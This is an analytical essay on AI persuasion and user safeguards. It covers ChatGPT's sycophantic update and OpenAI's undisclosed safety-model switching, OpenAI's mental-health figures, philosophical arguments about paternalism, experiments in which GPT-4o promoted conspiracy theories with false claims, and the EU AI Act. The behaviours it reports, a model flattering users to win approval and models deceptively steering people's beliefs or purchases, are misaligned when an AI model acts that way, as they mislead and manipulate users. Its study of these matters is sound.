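User approval misled OpenAI a second time, during testing. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' reactions. Those reactions were a weak basis for the decision, because a model can win approval by flattering users.

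OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back any model that behaved badly, even if its metrics looked good. It also promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models in advance, "whether 'subtle' or not".

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models as ChatGPT's default, according to 9to5Mac. It came with a router, software that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. At first, the router was meant to match the model to the difficulty of the question.

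OpenAI also took GPT-4o away. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users attached to it complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Free users did not get it back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

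Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o disappeared. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which relays a Wired report. People who posted about the removal probably cared about the model more than most users did, so these figures do not show how common such attachment was overall.

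In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies than its predecessor, GPT-4o, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most*. Routing let subscribers keep GPT-4o for most conversations while another model handled the riskiest ones, though OpenAI did not describe it as a compromise.

### How the switch works

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It said it was doing this because reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

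The system was running by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said the trigger was "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. For example, someone describing a happy reunion with a sister is discussing an emotional topic but needs no protection. The German technology site heise online pointed out in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that the threshold for a switch was unclear.

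The router chooses a model for each message separately. If a user mentions a panic attack and then asks for a soup recipe, one model may answer the first message and another the second. This keeps the restriction short, but it can change the chatbot's tone halfway through a conversation. Like SHIELD, the router may miss an attachment that grows over weeks, although Turley didn't say in his statement how much of the earlier conversation the router uses.

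Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. Samaa TV reported in *OpenAI faces backlash over ChatGPT model switching rules* that users could not turn the feature off. In the OpenAI community forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber also complained that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o.

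On 3 October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise distress and respond to it better. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now handled sensitive questions as well as the reasoning model did, and answered faster. OpenAI therefore began sending sensitive messages addressed to GPT-4o and other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model.

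The switch offers little protection against commercial persuasion. A saver who calmly asks whether to buy a fund shows no distress, so a router with the same trigger would let the original model keep promoting it.

### One user's test of the trigger

Before Turley's statement, users had found signs of the switch in the technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's replies. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges in which this data named the model that had answered. Some replies came from gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented.

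Several of the messages that triggered the switch showed no sign of distress. Lex had named the chatbot Nexus. The selected model answered when Lex asked it to "distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when Lex wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". A question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's also triggered a switch.

The two requests for a summary are suggestive, but they differ in both the praise and the name and came at different points in a conversation. Lex concludes that any emotional or personal message triggers the router, but 48 exchanges from one user can't establish that. Lex also used another AI model to sort the data, and nobody has peer-reviewed the analysis. It does show that harmless messages sometimes triggered a switch, which fits Turley's broad description, but not that the replacement replies were worse.

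Lex calls the system undisclosed, which is only partly fair. OpenAI had announced four weeks earlier that it would route sensitive conversations to a different model. But the example it gave was much narrower than the system's actual use, and ChatGPT showed no notice when it switched models.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives figures on three kinds of sensitive conversation. One is emotional reliance, in which a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

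| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met the standard in an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

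If ChatGPT still had the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April, the 0.15% who show signs of heightened attachment in a given week would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially.

OpenAI set the standard itself by writing guides to desirable and undesirable replies, which it checked with outside mental health experts. To test its models, it estimated how often replies in real use fell short of the guides, asked clinicians to judge replies to difficult conversations, and ran an automated grader on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the automated scores for emotional reliance as 0.507 and 0.976. It cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's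 ordinary replies to emotionally attached users were bad.

The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated grader did. In the automated test, failures on emotional reliance fell by about 95% between August and October. The clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the improvement over GPT-4o should have been larger. The clinicians may have rated different conversations or applied a stricter standard. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their 42% seems a safer guide than the automated test's 97%, although OpenAI recruited them and chose what to publish.

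All three measures concern ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether anyone became less dependent on it. A user may read a sensible suggestion to call a friend but keep chatting with ChatGPT.

The figures also mostly describe the retrained model, not the switch. The clinicians' comparison comes closest to the effect of routing, because routing gave GPT-4o users replies from GPT-5. Its benefit would then depend on how many of the relevant messages the router caught:

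fall in undesired replies = share of relevant messages caught × 42%

A router that caught half of these messages would cut undesired replies to attached GPT-4o users by about 21%, assuming the messages it caught resembled the difficult conversations the clinicians judged.

OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives. According to its estimates, at most 900 messages in a million fall into any of the three categories. A detector that caught all 900 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would also flag about 999 harmless messages, so more than half of the switches would be unnecessary. Users' complaints about pointless switches and the company's worries about people in crisis could therefore both have been justified.

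A direct test would have both the user's chosen model and the replacement answer messages that the router had flagged. Independent clinicians would rate the replies without knowing which model wrote which. The test would also count how many of the flagged messages had needed special care. Researchers would have to follow users for weeks or months to find out whether people fared better, and OpenAI would have to share data about very private conversations.

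### A product changed without consent

Paying users objected that they were not getting the model they had chosen. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the switches "silent overrides" and said that adults should be able to pick the model that suits their work and their tolerance for risk. Others felt patronised, or objected that OpenAI was failing to distinguish clearly between protecting children and restricting everyone.

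Some users also believed that GPT-4o had done them good. When OpenAI finally withdrew it, one user wrote, "I owe my renewed will to live to GPT-4o", according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. Another complained that GPT-5.2, a later model, kept trying to calm everything down. Such posts can't establish how often GPT-4o helped people, but they are a reminder that more cautious replies are not always kinder.

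Many experts and users welcomed the new protections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, which reposts a TechCrunch report and connects the change to a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that other experts warned that chatbots can encourage emotional dependence and reinforce harmful thinking, especially in people with a history of mental illness. In their account of the April update, OpenAI's staff had also named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns. A lawsuit's claims are not proof, and the experts' warning includes no estimate of how many people are affected, but even a rare reply that endorses self-starvation can do serious harm.

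Critics often held OpenAI to a principle set out by its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a post of 16 September 2025, he wrote that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults", and that an adult who asked for flirtatious talk should get it, as Lex quotes him. Lex argues that the router contradicts this. However, the post also dealt with teenagers' safety, and OpenAI's later version of the principle promises freedom "within appropriate safeguards". Sending a suicidal adult's message to a more careful model is compatible with that, but replacing the chosen model because someone said "That's amazing, Nexus" is much harder to defend on the same grounds.

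The lack of notice is the easiest objection to address. ChatGPT could show the model's name beside each reply and explain why the model had changed, without removing the protection. Someone in distress might find such a label cold or accusing, so it would need careful wording. Whether to let users turn routing off is a harder question, because the people most attached to a flattering model may be the first to do so.

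### From GPT-4o's retirement to December 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since free users had lost access in August. Even 0.1% may be enough people to matter, given that OpenAI had changed its product for the 0.15% who showed signs of emotional attachment. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

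Meanwhile, OpenAI had given users more control over tone. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) described the November 2025 model as warmer and more empathetic. By January 2026, users could choose a style such as Friendly and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings openly restore some of what GPT-4o's users had missed. Warmth need not mean sycophancy, since a reply can be friendly and still point out that a plan is bad.

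OpenAI also kept adjusting the defaults. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and more measured in February. In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, then cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which can tempt people to keep chatting. Since October 2025, its published rules for model behaviour have also discouraged language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance. These changes apply to every conversation with the model, including those a router would miss.

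In 2026 OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry context forward so that ChatGPT can recognise risks that become clear only over time. Judging messages one by one can miss these risks. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

Safety switching has outlasted the model that made it controversial. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from its fast model to a reasoning model, so they now decide when a question needs more thought. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The notes do not specify what triggers a switch or whether users see a notice, and they list no further change to safety switching through the end of October.

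Other companies' software can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Supporters are also still campaigning to save the model, and in October one asked OpenAI to make it open-weight, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-4o for as long as they liked. No company could switch them to another model in the middle of a conversation or, as OpenAI did in April 2025, withdraw a harmful version.

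## Who decides how much protection a user gets

People who run a model on their own computer can choose their own safeguards or use none. Users of ChatGPT or the price-comparison website mostly get the safeguards that the company chose. The table compares the seven designs. Some exist only as experiments or proposals, so their rows describe how they would probably work.

| Safeguard | Who turns it on | Can the user turn it off? | What it does | Can the user see it act? | Information lost |
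|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or sponsorship label | The company, sometimes because the law requires it | Not if the law requires it | Advises | Yes | None |
| Cap on length or speed | The company, or the user through a setting | Only if it is a setting | Alters | Partly: replies are short or slow, but the cuts are invisible | Facts, both true and false |
| Rewriting layer | The company, or a user with their own rewriter | Only if the company allows it or the user runs it | Alters | Only if the original is available | Tone, and any fact the rewriter drops or distorts |
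| Warden | The company or the user | Depends on who runs it, but users can ignore the notes | Advises | Yes, when it writes a note | None, though a wrong note can discredit good advice |
| Browser alerts | The user | Yes | Advises | Yes | None |
| Break reminders and time limits | The company, sometimes because the law requires it | Users can usually click past reminders, but not Character.AI's ban for under-18s | Reminders advise; limits and bans block | Yes | None with a reminder, the rest of the conversation with a limit |
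| Model switching | OpenAI | No | Alters | Only by asking which model is active | The chosen model's reply |

Safeguards that alter a chatbot's replies can work without users noticing, unlike those that give advice, which are easy to see. An off switch is therefore of little use unless users also know when the safeguard is acting.

### Protecting a choice and overriding it

The classic argument against paternalism comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. In his view, their own good is a reason to argue with or try to persuade them, but not to compel them.

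Mill did accept some protections. He thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because any buyer would want to know that it is dangerous. He also thought a passer-by could pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, since the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the passer-by should only give a warning, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

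The bridge example helps distinguish protecting a choice from overriding it. Suppose the saver wants to be able to withdraw her £5,000 at any time, and the chatbot has told her that withdrawals from the fund are free. A note about the withdrawal charge helps her get what she already wants. But if she knows about the charge and still prefers the fund, a safeguard that blocks the purchase replaces her judgement with someone else's. The warden came close to this when it encouraged people to invest cautiously, although their stated goal was the highest return.

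Gerald Dworkin defended a limited form of paternalism in his essay *Paternalism* (1972). He argued that rational people would agree in advance to some restrictions, much as they buy insurance, because they know they sometimes act carelessly or under pressure. For example, they might accept an enforced waiting period before acting on an irreversible decision made in fear or depression. But Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict others. He thought society must achieve the same end without restricting liberty if it can, even if doing so is expensive or inconvenient.

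By that standard, OpenAI's model switching goes too far in ordinary conversations. When a user writes something affectionate but harmless, ChatGPT could offer a more careful model and let the user decline. An offer may not be enough for someone in a suicidal crisis, whose state of mind is closer to Mill's exception. The case for an automatic switch therefore depends heavily on how well the software recognises a crisis.

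Some safeguards restrict only the seller. A rule against lying about withdrawal charges, for example, takes no choice away from the saver. Mill himself accepted public controls against fraud in trade. The charge of paternalism applies more strongly to time limits and forced model switches than to rules on what a shopping chatbot may say.

### Defaults and limits that users set in advance

Chatbot companies cannot entirely avoid influencing users. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give the example of a school cafeteria. Its manager has to put some foods first, and the order affects what children eat. A chatbot company likewise has to choose how long replies are and which button is larger. Thaler and Sunstein favour arrangements that make people better off by their own standards and leave every option open. They call these arrangements nudges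 if they are easy and cheap to avoid.

ChatGPT's break reminder is a nudge because users can dismiss it with one click, unlike Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. A default reply length would also be a nudge if users could change it easily, but many people never change a default, even one that doesn't suit them. A company could therefore use a default to promote a fund. Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity test, under which an institution should not adopt a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public. A website that shortened its replies to leave out a fund's losses would fail this test.

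Defaults can also differ between conversations. In *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum suggests that default rules for handling data could depend on the type of user and the subject, so that data about mental health is treated differently from data about restaurant recommendations. Safeguards against persuasion could work the same way, though the software would have to examine each conversation to decide which default applied.

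Users can also set limits for themselves before anyone tries to persuade them. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The saver could similarly set her account to require a 24-hour pause before any investment above £1,000. If a chatbot later talked her into the fund, the pause would enforce her earlier, calm decision to wait.

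But the saver may know more on Tuesday than she did on Sunday. If she has learned from the chatbot that the savings account has a withdrawal penalty too, the pause could make her miss a good offer. Mill gives a reason not to make such limits permanent. He opposed enforcing contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up entirely. A sensible compromise would let the saver cancel her limit at any time, but with a day's delay, so that a chatbot couldn't get the limit lifted and make the sale in the same conversation.

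Self-set limits reach only people who expect to need them. Someone who doesn't think a chatbot could influence them is unlikely to set one.

### Whether safeguards also block good persuasion

The strongest objection to reducing persuasion is that people are sometimes wrong and benefit from hearing why. The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation that took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral subject.

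On a 0–100 scale, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded significantly after two months. It was smaller among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but their belief still fell by 5.8 points.

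These figures come from the original paper. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, described in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the paper. The corrected summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

The persuasion also appears to have been honest. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Teams with some of the same researchers have since used AI dialogues against other conspiracy theories, in Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* and Costello, Rabb and colleagues' *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

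The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and at first allowed it to lie. The table shows three of their four experiments, all with versions of GPT-4o.

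| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard model | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard model told to use accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

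Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. Refutation had one advantage in the first experiment, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far.

The instruction to be accurate reduced the promotion effect by about 7.3 points (62%). It reduced the refutation effect by only 1.9 points (15%), which was not statistically significant. This partly answers the objection, since a safeguard that targets falsehood can remove much more harmful persuasion than good persuasion.

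A safeguard that weakens all arguments equally is harder to justify. Suppose *p* is the share of persuasive conversations that promote a false theory, and a point of belief matters equally in either direction. The instruction to be accurate breaks even when

*p* × 7.35 = (1 − *p*) × 1.92

which gives a share of about 21%. A length cap that reduced both of the standard model's effects by the same proportion would break even only when *p* reached about 52%. These shares are rough, because the researchers recruited the groups for each experiment separately, and nobody has tested a length cap on these conversations. But the comparison shows how much more bad persuasion there has to be before a blunt safeguard is worthwhile.

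Even when instructed to be accurate, the model raised belief in mostly false theories by 4.6 points, which suggests that selective use of true or nearly true claims can mislead people. The instruction was in the system prompt, so a company that wanted to mislead its customers could leave it out. A refusal built into the model would be harder to avoid. When the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

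Safeguards that rely on how a conversation feels could favour an AI that misleads users. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5). They also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative, perhaps because it supported an idea they already found plausible. A warden that relies on such impressions could therefore flag an AI that honestly disputes a false claim and miss a friendly one that lies.

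Correcting falsehoods afterwards worked well. When participants learned that the AI had misled them and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the researchers knew who had heard false claims, whereas on a commercial website someone would first have to discover the deception.

Labels are easier to reconcile with good persuasion. Participants in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. Advice that leaves the argument in place also fits Mill's view that people need to hear opposing arguments to understand their own opinions.

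Having these safeguards doesn't give a company permission to correct its users' beliefs whenever it likes. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the 2026 experiments as false and 2% as true, so some cases were uncertain even there. People disagree much more about what counts as a mistake in politics and religion. It also matters whether the user asked for the argument. If someone writes "change my mind", a safeguard that weakened the reply would work against that request.

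### Who should run the safeguard

A provider can protect every user without asking them to install anything, and it can act before a reply appears. It also sees the most of the conversation. But the provider may be two companies, one that made the model and one that runs the website. If the chatbot recommends a fund, for example, the website may profit from the sale. The model's maker has no direct interest in that sale, but it earns money when businesses use its model, so it too has a reason not to impose strict rules on them.

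The Future of Privacy Forum argues that being open about how personalisation supports advertising may be the only way to keep users' trust. Telling a saver that a website uses her savings goals to choose adverts would help her, but it wouldn't stop the website from using them.

An independent monitor would have no commission at stake, as long as the website neither paid for it nor chose it. But like a warden, it would have to read private conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that law enforcement and other third parties may want the intimate profiles that personalised chatbots build.

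Independent auditors could detect some steering without reading anyone's conversation. They could inspect the system prompt, then talk to the chatbot as invented savers with different goals. If it recommended the fund to all of them, the auditors would have good evidence of steering. This method would suit the comparison website, where one instruction affects every customer. It would not protect users from a reply that went wrong in only one conversation, or from a company that changed its prompt after the audit.

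A tool on the user's own device keeps the conversation away from another company and can work for the user alone. The Forum notes that running a tool locally may be impossible when it needs to process a lot of text at once or reason through many steps. A warden that had to compare a long conversation with a fund's terms could be too demanding for the device. A browser extension also can't read a conversation in a separate phone app.

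The larger difficulty is that an optional tool protects only the users who install it. AI Watchdog's dismissible alerts reduced compliance by 18 percentage points in its experiment. If 5% of users installed such a tool and it worked equally well for them, the average reduction across all users would be 0.9 points. A provider could achieve a 1.8-point reduction by applying a safeguard a tenth as effective to everyone. But users who installed the tool would be much better protected, and they wouldn't have to trust the seller.

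### When the safeguard itself steers

Any system that can weaken an argument can also be used to strengthen one. The philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum offer a way to judge such influence. Their 2019 definition of manipulation, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, is "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. On this view, manipulation differs from other influence because it is hidden, so people can't take it into account.

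A rewriter secretly instructed to make the fund sound safer would meet this definition if it exploited a known weakness, such as people's fear of losses. So would an artificial delay designed to make a sales pitch seem carefully considered. The saver can see a warden's note but may not know the motive behind it. If the warden belonged to a bank, she would need to know that before she let the note put her off a rival's fund.

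Other philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. If it is wrong mainly because it is hidden, a clear sponsorship label removes much of the wrong, even if the shopper still buys the sponsored book. But if it is wrong because it exploits biases, a labelled sales pitch can still be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition, and the bookshop experiment supports this, since the chatbots kept most of their influence even when the sponsorship was labelled.

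Openness about the safeguard is still worth having. A company could say who operates the safeguard, publish its instructions and show users which replies it changed. Users' trust is a poor substitute for these checks. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people's trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that refuted it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about autonomy

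OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Both companies give considerable weight to users' right to decide, but they also let other businesses shape the responses users get.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out relevant facts. A model may tell someone that a theory has no evidence behind it but should not try to persuade them. It may argue a side when a user asks it to. OpenAI's release notes list two later updates, one in December 2025 that added principles for under-18s and one in August 2026 that dealt mainly with relationships with teenagers, false premises and the model's capabilities.

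The words "of its own" allow the model to serve someone else's agenda. In one of the document's examples, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model presents that view to a user who may not know about the instruction. A business can also explicitly override the default rule against lying, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some deliberate deception. The comparison website could probably tell the model to speak in favour of the fund. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT itself, where outside businesses may not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

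OpenAI justifies giving businesses this freedom partly by predicting that they will lose customers if they restrict users too much. This check may work for restrictions, which people notice, but it works less well for persuasion, since most people in the bookshop experiment reported no bias even when the chatbot was openly promoting certain books.

Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Under *Claude's Constitution*, the model should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants to fix software in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then help. Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test resembles Dworkin's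 appeal to what rational people would agree to in advance.

The constitution lists being non-manipulative among Claude's standards of honesty, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Businesses can still restrict what Claude discusses, and Claude should generally assume they have a legitimate reason. For example, an airline may tell it not to discuss the weather so customers don't mistake its remarks for official advice on delays. An instruction not to discuss withdrawal charges would be much more harmful, and Anthropic says businesses should get less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm increases. It also says users have some entitlements that businesses can't override. Anthropic calls the balance between users' freedom and their wellbeing a difficult question.

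Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. Their principles mainly describe the model, and don't guarantee that the companies will tell users about every filter around it or every switch to a different model. The Model Spec does promise openness about significant changes to how ChatGPT behaves.

### What Article 5 bans and what it leaves out

The EU's AI Act adds a legal limit to these voluntary principles. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms). Its wording closely follows a 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote. A system breaks the rule if it meets all of these conditions:

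- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They cause someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

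Suppose the comparison website's chatbot falsely tells the saver that withdrawals are free, and she buys the fund because of it. That is deception, and it impaired her decision. If she later needs the money urgently and loses a large part of it to the withdrawal charge, Article 5 may apply. If the charge is £20, Article 5 probably doesn't apply, although other consumer law may. El-Sayed and colleagues would call both cases process harm. Article 5 leaves out most manipulation with small consequences, even when it affects millions of people.

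It also leaves out rational persuasion, and the Act's introductory text says that lawful advertising practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. It would be difficult to challenge a chatbot that made only true claims in favour of the fund, however one-sided, or one that changed people's opinions without leading them to any particular decision.

Another difficulty is proving what someone would otherwise have done. The bookshop experiment is strong evidence that the chatbots changed many decisions, but it can't identify which shoppers would have chosen differently. A regulator could run a similar experiment with a company's real chatbot if it had access to the chatbot's instructions and permission to test a version without them. It would still have to show significant harm, and in the bookshop experiment the only loss was that shoppers might have enjoyed their free book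 less than another one.
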